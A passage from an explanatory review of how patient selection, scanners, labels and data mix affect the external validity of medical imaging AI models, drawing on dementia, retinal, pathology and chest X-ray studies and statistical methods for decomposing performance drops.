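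Age may have hidden part of the loss. In ADNI, patients and controls had nearly the same average age, 74.9 and 74.2. In the Dutch data, the patients averaged 73.1 and the controls 63.2. The AUC formula used earlier for predicted risks has a general form for any measure that is normally distributed in both groups:

AUC = Φ(difference in means / √(variance in one group + variance in the other))

Based on the published standard deviations, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.53 in ADNI and 0.76 in the Dutch data. Brains shrink with age as well as with Alzheimer's disease, so the younger controls in the Dutch data may have helped a classifier that responds to shrinkage. The team corrected for head size but mentions no correction for age. If the controls had been as old as the patients, the fall in performance might have been larger.

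In *Differences in cohort study data affect external validation of artificial intelligence models*, Birkenbihl, Emon and colleagues (2020) tried to isolate the effect of who takes part in a study. They trained a model on ADNI to predict dementia from brain volumes, memory scores and genes, then tested it on AddNeuroMed, a European research cohort designed to resemble ADNI. The participants with dementia still differed. They averaged 15.2 years of education in ADNI and 9.4 in AddNeuroMed, and 45% were women in ADNI, compared with 63% in AddNeuroMed.

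The model's concordance index, a version of the AUC for the timing of a diagnosis, was 0.83 in ADNI and 0.81 in AddNeuroMed. It rose to 0.88 among AddNeuroMed participants chosen to resemble ADNI's in age, sex, education, memory score and a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. Birkenbihl and colleagues take this as evidence that differences between cohorts lower performance. But 0.88 is higher than the model's score in ADNI, so matching must have done more than restore lost performance. It may have selected people whose outcomes were easier to predict, or the result may be due to chance, since only about 20 of the matched participants developed dementia. Averaging over 100 rounds of matching does not rule out chance, because each round draws on the same few cases.

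### Scanners without a change of diagnosis

The effect of scanners is easier to see in a model that estimates brain shrinkage than in one that makes a diagnosis. In *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data*, Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to reproduce a radiologist's 0-to-4 rating of shrinkage around the hippocampus. One neuroradiologist rated all 3,117 scans, so differences in how hospitals diagnose patients could not affect the labels.

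The team changed the source of the training scans but kept the number of scans at 1,568 and the mix of ratings the same. The varied training set combined scans from ADNI and AddNeuroMed with scans from a Swedish memory clinic and a group of other European clinics. The table gives the agreement with the radiologist as a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of radiologists usually reach 0.6 to 0.8.

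| Test scans | Trained on ADNI alone | Trained on the varied set |
|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AddNeuroMed | 0.72 | Used in training |
| First outside clinic | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Second outside clinic | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The scanner is the most likely cause of the failure at the first clinic. Its images had visibly different contrast between brain tissues, and the ADNI-trained network consistently underrated shrinkage there. Unfamiliar diseases did not obviously reduce the network's agreement with the radiologist. Across the European clinics, agreement was higher for patients with Lewy body dementia (0.63) or Parkinson's dementia (0.69) than for those with Alzheimer's disease (0.51), the only dementia the network had trained on. Mårtensson and colleagues suggest this is because the Alzheimer's patients had more shrinkage, and the network underrated greater shrinkage the most.

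Adding only AddNeuroMed to the training data did not improve agreement at the first clinic, where kappa went from 0.34 to 0.33. Adding the Swedish clinic's scans raised kappa to 0.51. Adding scans from the other European clinics raised it only to 0.38 but cut the mean squared error from 0.75 to 0.44. Kappa probably understates that gain because it depends on rounding each prediction to a whole number. The improvements seem to have come from scans made without a shared protocol.

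This result does not show that a diagnostic model would perform equally well on new diseases. A shrunken hippocampus should get the same rating whatever caused it, but a model trained only on people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people has no label for any other disease. Mårtensson and colleagues expect such a model to misclassify Lewy body dementia as Alzheimer's disease in many patients.

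### Scans from 39 Paris hospitals

The archive of the public hospitals in and around Paris is very different from ADNI. It covers 39 hospitals, several decades of equipment and every disease for which doctors order a brain scan. In *Automatic quality control of brain T1-weighted magnetic resonance images*, Bottani, Burgos and colleagues (2021) graded 5,500 images from it whose file descriptions suggested the standard type of scan used in dementia research. Of these, 26% were not usable whole-brain scans, 30% were poor, 28% were medium and 16% were good.

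Many of the patients had received gadolinium, a contrast agent that makes tumours and some other lesions easier to see. It was used in 41% of the good images and 76% of the poor ones. Doctors do not need it for every disease, so both its use and the image quality can give clues to the diagnosis the doctor suspected.

The same group then tested dementia classifiers on the archive in *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* (2023). Differences in image quality and contrast agent between the diagnostic groups raised balanced accuracy by more than 17 percentage points. Once the team removed these differences, the classifiers performed very poorly. Performance was considerably lower than in ADNI both before and after the differences were removed.

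A hypothetical example shows how easily a model can gain accuracy from differences in gadolinium use. If 30% of dementia patients and 64% of the others had received gadolinium, a model that labelled every scan without it "dementia" would have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 64%. Its balanced accuracy would be 67%, which is 17 percentage points above chance, without using any information about the brain.

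The 17 points therefore measure the effect of a shortcut that came from routine care and that ADNI's shared protocol avoids. Sicker and more varied patients, worse images, unfamiliar scanners and less reliable labels could all contribute to the remaining gap between Paris and ADNI. The Paris study identified patients by the diagnostic codes in their hospital records, whereas ADNI's doctors examined each participant for research. The Paris results do not show how much each cause contributed.

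### A 2026 test in a Chinese cohort

Newer models transfer between countries much better than earlier ones did. In *Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network trained first on brain structure, using scans from more than 200 sites, and then on Alzheimer's disease, using 6,856 ADNI scans. Without retraining, it distinguished Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition with an AUC of 0.913 in a Chinese cohort, compared with above 0.96 in earlier tests on Western cohorts.

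This is good evidence that the model works on people from another population and on a scanner that was not used in its training. It is weaker evidence that the model would work in a clinic. All the scans came from one machine at a Beijing hospital, and the team removed poor ones. The diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease required at least mild dementia on a standard scale. On a 30-point cognitive test, these patients averaged 17.0 and the healthy group 28.6, so doctors would have little need for a scan to tell the two groups apart. ADNI generally required participants with Alzheimer's disease to score at least 20 when they joined, so the Chinese patients may have been easier cases than those in the training data.

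The AUC calculation also left out scans from people with memory complaints or mild cognitive impairment, who made up more than half of the cohort's 1,105 scans. Lu and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of the model's scores in every group, which is enough to estimate how including these people would change the AUC, using the formula for two normal distributions.

| Alzheimer's disease compared with | Estimated AUC |
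|---|---|
| Normal cognition | 0.91 |
| Memory complaints, normal test results | 0.82 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 0.68 |
| Everyone else in the cohort | 0.81 |

The first estimate agrees with the published value, which suggests the approximation is reasonable. Every row uses the same model, scanner and patients with Alzheimer's disease. Changing only the comparison group lowers the AUC by 0.10, about twice as much as moving from the Western cohorts to China did.

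The estimates for mild impairment may understate the model's accuracy, because many of these people already have early Alzheimer's disease and a high score may be a correct warning. Of 124 people with mild impairment whom the team followed, 57 developed Alzheimer's dementia. The model had flagged 49 of them (86%), but also 33 of the 67 who had not developed it by their last visit. Predicting who will develop dementia is closer to what clinics need to do, and the specificity of about 51% is far below the 86% among healthy people, though some of those 33 may develop dementia later. The team chose the threshold on this cohort, which tends to inflate both sets of figures.

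### Does a second research cohort stand in for a clinic?

External tests were rare for a long time. Lu and colleagues cite three reviews in which 2 of 81, 6 of 114 and 0 of 16 studies used independent data. Some tests counted as external use data from the same research project as the training data. *Multimodal AI for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis*, a 2026 systematic review, lists a model trained on the first phase of ADNI and tested on the second as externally validated.

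The hippocampus study provides the most direct evidence on scanners. Its ADNI-trained network passed the test on AddNeuroMed, with an agreement of 0.72, but would have failed at one of the two outside clinics, with 0.34. AddNeuroMed had copied ADNI's scanning methods and excluded many of the same kinds of patients, so the network's success there could not have predicted its failure at the clinic. The network did well at the other clinic, so testing at only one clinic can also mislead.

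Whether results from a second cohort show that a model will work for patients depends on who is in that cohort. The Chinese cohort differed in country, ethnicity and equipment, but it had no separate groups for frontotemporal or Lewy body dementia, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model can distinguish these diseases from Alzheimer's. The Dutch biobank was closer to a clinic because its controls had sought help for their memory, but the researchers used only its participants with Alzheimer's disease, mild impairment or memory complaints.

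The Freiburg and Paris results are several years old, and current systems may do better, especially those that use more than an MRI scan. *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis*, a 2026 review, describes a 2024 system that used data from 51,269 participants in nine datasets to distinguish ten causes of dementia. The review also reports that performance on outside data still varied with entry criteria, demographics and diagnostic labels.

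*Machine learning-enhanced non-amnestic Alzheimer's disease diagnosis from MRI and clinical features* (2026) studies people whose Alzheimer's disease does not begin with memory loss, a group doctors often misdiagnose. Its models use cognitive tests and MRI scans from standard care to separate these patients from people whose impairment has another cause, a distinction clinics have to make. Adding measurements from across the brain worked better than relying on the size of the hippocampus, the usual sign of typical Alzheimer's disease. Everyone in this comparison has a cognitive impairment, so a model cannot score well just by recognising healthy volunteers.

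## Whether training data must resemble routine patients

Results like those from Freiburg and Paris make it tempting to conclude that a model will work on routine patients only if its developers trained it on such patients. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

- A model estimates the relation between the scan or record (X) and the diagnosis (Y) from its training patients.
- In a selected cohort, this relation differs from the one in ordinary care.
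- The model therefore makes errors on ordinary patients.
- Only a training set with the same mix of patients as ordinary care can prevent those errors.

A study that Bron and colleagues cite gives some support for this. Performance fell less on an outside dataset with similar entry criteria than on one with very different criteria. But only the statement about where a model's estimates come from holds without exception.

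### When selection does no harm

If a patient's chance of entering the dataset depends only on X, P(Y | X) is the same in the dataset as in the clinic. A cohort restricted to ages 60 to 70 has no 80-year-olds, but it can still give the correct rate of illness among 65-year-olds with a given scan. Such selection is harmless only if the model can also express the true relation between X and Y and the dataset covers the cases that doctors will meet.

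Statisticians call a model "well specified" if it can express the true relation. Models are usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable. If the model is well specified, this method leads to the best model for the target population even when the training patients are selected. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces this result to work by Shimodaira in 2000. A misspecified model becomes the best compromise for the training patients, which may be a poor one for everybody else.

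Suppose the normal level of a blood marker depends on age alone:

level = (age − 40)² / 100

A developer fits a straight line to people spread evenly between 60 and 70. Apart from random error, the result is:

predicted level = 6.33 + 0.5 × (age − 65)

| Age | True level | Line fitted to ages 60 to 70 | Line fitted to ages 40 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.25 | −3.67 | −1.67 |
| 60 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 5.83 |
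| 65 | 6.25 | 6.33 | 8.33 |
| 70 | 9.00 | 8.83 | 10.83 |
| 85 | 20.25 | 16.33 | 18.33 |

Between 60 and 70, the first line is never off by more than 0.17, so it would look excellent when tested on other members of the cohort. At 45 it predicts an impossible negative level, and at 85 it would make a healthy person's level look raised. Training on all ages halves the errors at 45 and 85 but makes the line much less accurate for people in their sixties, because even a representative sample can't make a straight line fit a curved relationship.

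Adding a squared term would make the curve right on average at every age, even if the developer fitted it only to people between 60 and 70. However, its estimates would be much less precise far outside that range. If the random scatter is the same at all ages, the curve's standard error is about 35 times as large at 85 as at 65.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) puts this price in general terms. For a large class of well-specified problems, it proves that no method can improve on maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor, and that the extra prediction error is roughly proportional to:

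Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of training patients. The Fisher information matrix I_S measures how much information one training patient provides about the model's parameters, I_T is the same quantity for a target patient, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. For the curve in the example, with a target population spread evenly from age 40 to 90, the trace is 3 if the training patients' ages are spread the same way and about 1,370 if they are all between 60 and 70. The developer would need more than 450 times as many patients from the narrow cohort to predict equally well.

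Neural networks can represent almost any curve, so fitting a curve of the wrong shape is less of a concern within the range of their training data. Outside that range, the data do not determine which curve the network follows. The training data therefore need to cover the range of patients seen in routine care, but not necessarily in the same proportions.

The condition that entry depends on X alone probably fails most often. Cohorts of confirmed diagnoses select patients on many factors that the scan doesn't show. Even perfect sampling at one hospital doesn't guarantee that the relation between X and the outcome will hold at another. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, point out that many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment. A model that predicts death there is largely predicting that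 decision, which depends on local practice.

### The case for curated training data

People who favour curated training data claim that a model learns a disease best from clear examples with reliable labels, and that developers can deal with the messiness of clinical practice later. They can hold this view without believing that research participants resemble ordinary patients.

Labels are the strongest part of this case. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic codes catch 80% of people with a disease and wrongly apply to 2% of everyone else. If 5% of patients have the disease, the records of 10,000 patients give 400 true cases and 190 false ones, so about a third of the "cases" don't have the disease. If the coding errors are otherwise random, the model learns:

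P(coded as ill | X) = 0.02 + 0.78 × P(Y=1 | X)

This ranks patients correctly but gives them the wrong risks, so a model trained on a large enough routine dataset could still have a good AUC. Real coding errors are unlikely to preserve the ranking, because doctors more often miss mild or unusual disease, and a model trained on their codes would learn to miss it too. A curated cohort that leaves out patients with doubtful diagnoses avoids mislabelling them, but a model trained on it has no examples of them to learn from.

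The question is simpler for rare diseases. So few consecutive patients are ill that hardly anyone would insist on training only on them. The training data can be enriched with extra cases, and if those cases are typical, a logit correction can adjust the model's predicted probabilities for the enrichment.

Routine archives also contain many poor-quality scans. In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) pretrained a foundation model, Neuro-JEPA, on 1.55 million routine MRI scans from a New York health system. A foundation model is a large model that developers pretrain on broad data, usually without diagnoses, then adapt to particular tasks with a smaller labelled set (fine-tuning). In a side experiment with 30% of the scans, the team put back 25,000 scans that its quality filter had removed, and average performance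 fell.

Many of those scans showed the wrong area or lacked much of the brain. Neuro-JEPA learns by predicting hidden parts of a scan from visible ones, so it can learn little from such scans. The experiment supports cleaning a routine archive but not replacing it with a research cohort, and slightly degraded images may still be worth keeping, as the retinal studies found. Cleaning can also affect which patients are included. The filter rejected scans that correlated poorly with a standard brain template, so it might also reject scans of brains distorted by large tumours.

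Models trained on routine data can still learn shortcuts. In *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia*, the use of contrast agent in ordinary care was a clue to the diagnosis.

### Evidence from pathology

*Tailored for Real-World* credits Campanella and colleagues with showing that pathology models built on small curated collections, such as the CAMELYON set of lymph node slides, were not good enough for practice. Pathologists learn to recognise hundreds of variants of disease, along with differences in how laboratories cut and stain tissue. Campanella and colleagues used uncurated prostate slides, but their study did not show how the system handled high-grade prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia, a common abnormality that can precede cancer.

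Training data from several hospitals can still lack the variety a model needs. *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology* tested a model trained on slides from more than one centre to find breast cancer in lymph nodes. The model did worse at a new hospital, and a small change in the reason for surgery also affected its performance considerably. After retraining on targeted examples, it missed no positive slides, although in a few it overlooked areas the size of a micro-metastasis.

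### Experiments that change the training patients

The ideal experiment would train one architecture on equal amounts of curated, routine and mixed data, then test every version on the same consecutive patients. No study seems to have done all of this. The hippocampus study by Mårtensson and colleagues came close for differences between scanners. Including clinical scans in the training set improved the model's agreement with the radiologist at one of the two outside clinics.

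Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied the mix of patients in the training data. They trained a model on a random sample of a dataset, then fine-tuned it on 11 sets of equal size, across which one group's share rose from 0% to 100%. For detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, accuracy in older people did not depend on their share of the fine-tuning data. For skin lesions, the model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

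Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's benefit from more training examples depends on whether the model represents the groups differently inside the network. They prove one version of this: if two groups' representations nearly coincide among patients with the same diagnosis, retraining the last layer on a different mix of groups cannot make accuracy diverge much between them. A group's scarcity in the initial training data, the model's initial accuracy in the group, and the group's class balance did not predict whether it would benefit from more examples.

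This is useful because a developer could check the representations before paying to collect more data. But the 0% result does not show that a model works for people absent from all of its training data, because the initial training data included the missing group. *Representation Matters* (2021) argues that representation in the data is fundamental to serving a whole population, though Alloula and colleagues note that the best mix in that study varied between tasks and was not always balanced.

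In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a chest X-ray foundation model to recognise an enlarged heart. They trained one version on younger patients, one on older patients and others on a mixture, always with 5,000 negative images, and tested every version on the same patients of all ages. The table gives the average precision, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity. The figures for older patients are calculated from the published differences.

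| Training patients | 100 positive images | 500 positive images |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 0.596 | 0.670 |
| 60 or over | 0.643 | 0.655 |
| Mixed ages | 0.538 | 0.654 |

With only 100 positive images, the mixed-age set gave the worst model, contrary to the argument for representative data. With 500, neither single-age set was significantly better than the mixture. On retinal photographs, by contrast, mixed training beat older-only training at 300 positive images but not at 400. The published intervals account for chance in the test patients but not in the training runs, so the result at 100 may depend on which images the team happened to draw.

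### Diversity and scale in foundation models

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, used the same method to train two models on very different populations, with 904,170 retinal photographs for each model. The people in one set, from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, had an average age of 69, and 8.7% had diabetic retinopathy. Those in the other, from a community programme in Shanghai, had an average age of 47, and 1.4% had the disease.

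After fine-tuning, the two models performed similarly in all 12 comparisons on Shanghai data and in 9 of 12 on Moorfields data. The Moorfields model was better in the other three, which all involved predicting strokes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that stroke risk shows up in subtle features of the blood vessels, whereas retinopathy produces distinct lesions, and they recommend pretraining on local data for tasks like stroke prediction.

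The overall scores hid differences between age groups. People over 70 made up 52% of the Moorfields set and 4% of the Shanghai one. In one comparison on retinopathy, the Shanghai model's AUC was 0.073 higher in people under 40 and 0.047 lower in those over 70. When the team replaced a third of the Moorfields photographs with synthetic ones of young people's eyes, some results for young people improved.

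Ethnicity and sex showed no consistent pattern, but this does not rule out an effect, since one gap among white patients reached 0.111 in favour of the model trained only on Chinese participants. Both models also learned from labelled images for each task. The study therefore shows that pretraining data need not closely resemble the target patients if the fine-tuning data do, but not that a finished model can be moved from London to Shanghai unchanged.

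Adding images seems to help less than adding variety. In *BioVFM-21M* (2025), more types of image raised the average AUC over 12 tasks by 0.97%, while 100 times as many images raised it by only 0.2%. *OpenMedQ* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a broad range of open data, beat versions of Google's Med-PaLM M with up to 562 billion on a set of pathology questions, though the larger versions led on two other sets. Variety here mostly means kinds of image, so a collection of X-rays, ultrasound and retinal photographs could count as varied even if it came entirely from well-insured adults.

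Pooling public datasets is the cheapest way to build a large training set. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) assembled 565,000 three-dimensional images from 1,034 datasets and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs, involving 65,000 images. The pooled data reflect the entry criteria of all those datasets, and the duplicates give some patients extra weight for no medical reason. When a cohort has stated criteria, a developer can at least work out which patients are missing.

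Routine archives can provide large datasets without piecing together separate sources. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, trained Neuro-VL on nearly a million brain studies from ordinary care in Michigan. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, in 16 of 17 comparisons on local data and on public datasets from 21 countries. On children's scans, which adult research cohorts lack, it scored 89%, compared with 62% for GPT-5.4. It also beat NeuroVFM, an earlier model from the same group, by an average of 23 percentage points. NeuroVFM was also trained on routine scans, so routine data cannot fully explain Neuro-VL's performance.

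Huang and colleagues make a similar claim about predicting age from brain scans. Two models pretrained without clinical scans failed at older ages, which the team takes as evidence for pretraining on clinical data. Those models had average errors of 5.4 and 6.2 years, compared with 4.4 for NeuroVFM and 2.8 for Neuro-JEPA. But a simple network with no pretraining had an error of 3.3 years, so a lack of clinical scans can't fully explain why the two models did worse.

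One health system's archive is still a selected dataset. Neuro-JEPA was trained on scans from a New York health system. Its average AUC was 0.053 higher than NeuroVFM's in that system, but only 0.016 higher at a Boston hospital. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers need data from more institutions.

### One model for every hospital?

Futoma and colleagues object to generalisability as a goal. They imagine a large hospital that builds a model to predict which patients will catch a contagious bowel infection. The model works well there but fails at a rural partner hospital, because only the large hospital has a programme to restrict antibiotics. In their view, the large hospital need not stop using the model. The rural hospital can apply the same methods to its own data, and a nearby hospital with similar practices might be able to use the model as it is.

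Training on both hospitals' patients would not necessarily help. Suppose patients with identical records have a 4% risk at one hospital and 12% at the other. A model trained on equal numbers from each, without knowing which is which, would predict 8% and be wrong at both. Futoma and colleagues argue that the demand for universal models often produces mediocre models like this, and that vendors encourage that demand because selling one product to many hospitals spreads the development cost. The studies they cite for the trade-off between generalisability and local performance mainly concern early warning scores for deteriorating patients. They accept that broad generalisability may be feasible for some imaging tasks, such as detecting diabetic retinopathy, and that it is desirable in research on how a disease works.

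Newer evidence gives some support to local training. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that continuing to pretrain a chest X-ray model on as few as 30,000 of one centre's own images can make it outperform openly available models.

A local model can still go out of date. If the large hospital ended its antibiotic programme, its model could fail even there. Futoma and colleagues therefore want hospitals to monitor performance continuously. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, makes the more modest proposal that each laboratory keep a small "challenge set" of its own slides, covering its usual range of stains, scanners and artefacts, and run the model on it before deployment and after every major change. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* likewise calls for validation in each laboratory and on each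 scanner.

One objection is that small hospitals lack the patients, as well as the money, to test or train a model locally. A hospital that scans 1,000 patients a year, 2% of whom have the disease, sees 20 cases. It would need more than 11 years to collect the 225 cases required to measure a sensitivity of 90% with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the model would find about 16 of the year's 20 cases instead of 18, but a model whose sensitivity was still 90% would find 16 or fewer in 13% of years. Collecting 30,000 images to train a local model would take 30 years.

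Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (2024) describes a model that needed 400 times less computing power to train than its predecessors. The paper also reports that the team could not install an older model in a secure Scottish data facility because IT staff considered the Python version it required a security risk.

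A small hospital with 980 patients a year who don't have the disease could measure a specificity of 90% to within about 1 percentage point. It can also track the share of patients flagged without waiting for diagnoses. To measure sensitivity well, it would need to pool its cases with other hospitals. Ten such hospitals would have 200 cases a year between them, although the average could hide a failure at one of them.

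## How much selected test data inflate reported performance

A model usually scores lower on patients from another hospital than on its developers' own test set. Selection is only one of several causes of this drop, and most studies cannot separate them, so the size of the drop does not show how much selection inflated the first score.

Factors other than selected test data can also make reported performance differ from performance in use. One is overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of its training patients that do not recur elsewhere. When developers try several models on one test set and report the best, its score is also partly luck. Scanners differ between hospitals, as do the doctors who supply the diagnoses. *Validation is not enough* followed models with fixed parameters over time and found that their performance moved away from the validation results even within one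 institution. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* adds local information systems, clinicians' behaviour and changing standards of care to these factors.

A test can therefore show that a model performs poorly without showing why. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used. At a large academic centre, the model had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. These figures are a good reason not to rely on the model there, but they don't show whether its developers had chosen unusual patients.

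### Wrong labels in a screening programme

Data from a Chinese screening programme for diabetic retinopathy show how much labels can matter. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (2024) tested how well a model detected referable retinopathy, which is serious enough to need a specialist. The test used 736,083 photographs of 237,824 people, taken in ordinary screening between 2014 and 2019.

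| | Earlier validation | Screening programme | Screening, after label correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92.5% | 79.6% | 92.1% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

To correct the labels, ophthalmologists re-read a sample of the photographs on which the model and the human graders had disagreed, without knowing either verdict. They agreed with the model on 560 of the 880 photographs that graders had called positive and the model had called negative, but on only 140 of the 2,710 that graders had called negative and the model had called positive. When the team applied these rates to the whole dataset, the fall in sensitivity almost disappeared.

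This method can only raise the model's measured performance, because nobody re-read the photographs on which the model and the graders agreed. If both missed a case, it still counts as a correct negative. They agreed that 632,457 photographs showed no referable disease. If even 1% of those were missed cases, the corrected sensitivity would be about 80%, roughly what it was before the correction.

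Most of the fall in specificity remained after the correction, but it does not measure the effect of selection alone either. The earlier scores came from a previous version of the model, which the team retrained with a different network design before this test. The screening data also excluded the 15% of original photographs that had failed quality control or had no label. Scores depend, too, on whether they are calculated per photograph or per person, because one flagged photograph is enough to flag a person. Before correction, the per-person sensitivity was 88.1% and the specificity 84.6%.

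### Scoring one model twice

The cleanest way to measure the effect of an entry rule is to keep the model, threshold, scanner and labels fixed, and score the same group of patients with and without the rule. Sensitivity in the full group is an average of the sensitivity among the cases that the rule keeps and those it removes, weighted by their numbers. Subtracting it from the sensitivity among the cases kept gives:

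inflation = share of cases removed × (sensitivity in cases kept − sensitivity in cases removed)

For the quality filter in Li and colleagues' retinal study from Inner Mongolia, this formula gives 0.224 × (96.2 − 53.3), or 9.6 percentage points. It also works for specificity if one counts people without the disease, and for the AUC if one counts pairs of one person with the disease and one without. A filter removes a larger share of pairs than of people. The filter in Li's study removed 22% of cases and 10% of images without the condition, but 30% of pairs.

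Under the same formula, a rule that removes 5% of cases can add at most 5 percentage points to sensitivity, even if the model would have missed every removed case. If the removed cases are as hard as the rest, sensitivity is not inflated. If they are easier, reported sensitivity is too low, as may have happened in the Freiburg dementia study, which left out many typical cases.

Such tests are rare because they need a diagnosis for the excluded patients, who were often excluded because they had no confirmed diagnosis. A team can sometimes avoid this problem by examining everyone, as Poschkamp and colleagues did at the German diabetes centre.

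### Splitting a fall into patient mix and a changed relation

When two datasets contain different people, nobody can score the same patients twice. But a team can estimate how much of the fall comes from a different mix of patients and how much from a different relation between X and Y. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the simplest version. Let Z₀(x) be the model's average error on patients with features x in the first dataset, and Z₁(x) the same for the second:

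rise in error = [average Z₀ over new patients − average Z₀ over old patients] + [average of (Z₁ − Z₀) over new patients]

The first bracket is the effect of patient mix and the second that of the changed relation. Suppose a developer's test set and a clinic both contain clear and difficult images:

| | Share of test set | Error in test set | Share in clinic | Error in clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
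| Clear images | 90% | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| Difficult images | 10% | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| All images | 100% | 7% | 100% | 16.8% |

The error rises by 9.8 points. Applying the test set's error rates to the clinic's patient mix would give an error of 13%, so the mix accounts for 6 points and the changed relation for the other 3.8. This split depends on the order of the changes. Changing the error rates first gives 6.6 points for the mix and 3.2 for the relation.

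A curated test set might contain no difficult images at all. Its error rate for them would then be unknown, and the calculation would be impossible. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing error rates only on the kinds of cases that both datasets contain. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of patients with features x in the two datasets, they define a shared mix:

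s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

This gives most weight to cases that are common in both and none to cases that either dataset lacks. In the example, the shared mix is 82% clear images and 18% difficult ones, and the fall splits into three steps:

| Step | Error before | Error after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the test set's mix to the shared mix, with the test set's error rates | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.6 points |
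| From the test set's error rates to the clinic's, with the shared mix | 8.6% | 12.0% | 3.4 points |
| From the shared mix to the clinic's mix, with the clinic's error rates | 12.0% | 16.8% | 4.8 points |

The last step includes any cases that the first dataset lacks. If that step is large, Cai and colleagues advise collecting more of those cases. A large middle step may require new labelled data from the clinic or additional features.

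When there are many features, the team trains a classifier to guess which dataset each patient came from, and gives more weight to patients whose dataset it cannot identify confidently. This method is hard to apply to medical images. Dack and Dai's network could identify the source of a chest X-ray almost every time, so comparing raw pixels would reveal hardly any shared cases. Cai and colleagues allow other descriptions of a case, such as a few chosen features or the label. A team could use age, disease stage and image quality, but the result would depend on which features it chose.

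*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples in which accuracy fell by similar amounts for different reasons. A model trained on a hospital's general patients to predict readmission within 30 days had an accuracy of 70% in that group and 53% in patients with heart failure. Most of the fall came from differences in patient mix. The diagnoses that contributed most were drug-related conditions and mental or substance use disorders in remission, and clinicians explained that substance use was a major cause of heart failure at that hospital. The accuracy of another model, which predicted whether people had public health insurance, fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana because the relation between people's characteristics, especially income, and their insurance status differed between the two states.

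Neither part corresponds exactly to selection bias. A new scanner changes the images, so its effect can appear as a change in patient mix. Selection can also appear as a changed relation, as it did when Dockès and colleagues simulated excluding patients who had a low dose of contrast dye. The split narrows down the possible causes, but identifying the cause requires someone who knows how both datasets were created.

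A small average drop in accuracy can also hide a larger drop in a subgroup of patients. Singh and colleagues give the example of a readmission model with an accuracy of 85% at one hospital and 83% at another. If the whole drop occurred in a tenth of the patients, accuracy for that group would fall by 20 percentage points. The team therefore proposes a statistical test for whether any sufficiently large subgroup has had an unacceptable drop.

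### Which score should change

Which scores change is another clue to the cause. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, distinguishes prognostic from diagnostic models. A prognostic model predicts a future event from features that help to cause it, such as age and cholesterol. If a new hospital has a different mix of features but each combination carries the same risk, a well-calibrated model stays calibrated while its AUC changes. A diagnostic model infers a disease from its effects, such as symptoms or findings on a scan. If only the prevalence changes, as with enrichment, the model's AUC stays the same while its calibration changes.

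Van Amsterdam tested part of this theory on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The variance of the relative change in AUC was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (interval 3.4 to 15.1). However, only 16 of the validations involved diagnostic models, and repeated validations of one model are not independent. The data contained no usable measure of calibration, so Van Amsterdam could not test the half of the theory that concerns it.

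If a prognostic model's AUC falls but its calibration holds, the cause may simply be a narrower range of patients, as in UK Biobank. The theory is less helpful for diagnostic models because a change in disease spectrum can lower their AUC too, as van Amsterdam acknowledges. Van Amsterdam adds that if neither calibration nor AUC changes, the two hospitals probably had similar patients, so the validation was not demanding.

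### Fractures on CT scans

Most of the evidence compares results between studies rather than within one. In *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues (2026) meta-analysed 44 studies. They called a group of patients "selected" if the study had excluded people with, for example, implants, metastases or fractures caused by another disease. The table gives the pooled per-patient results for AI working alone.

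| Test data | Studies | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
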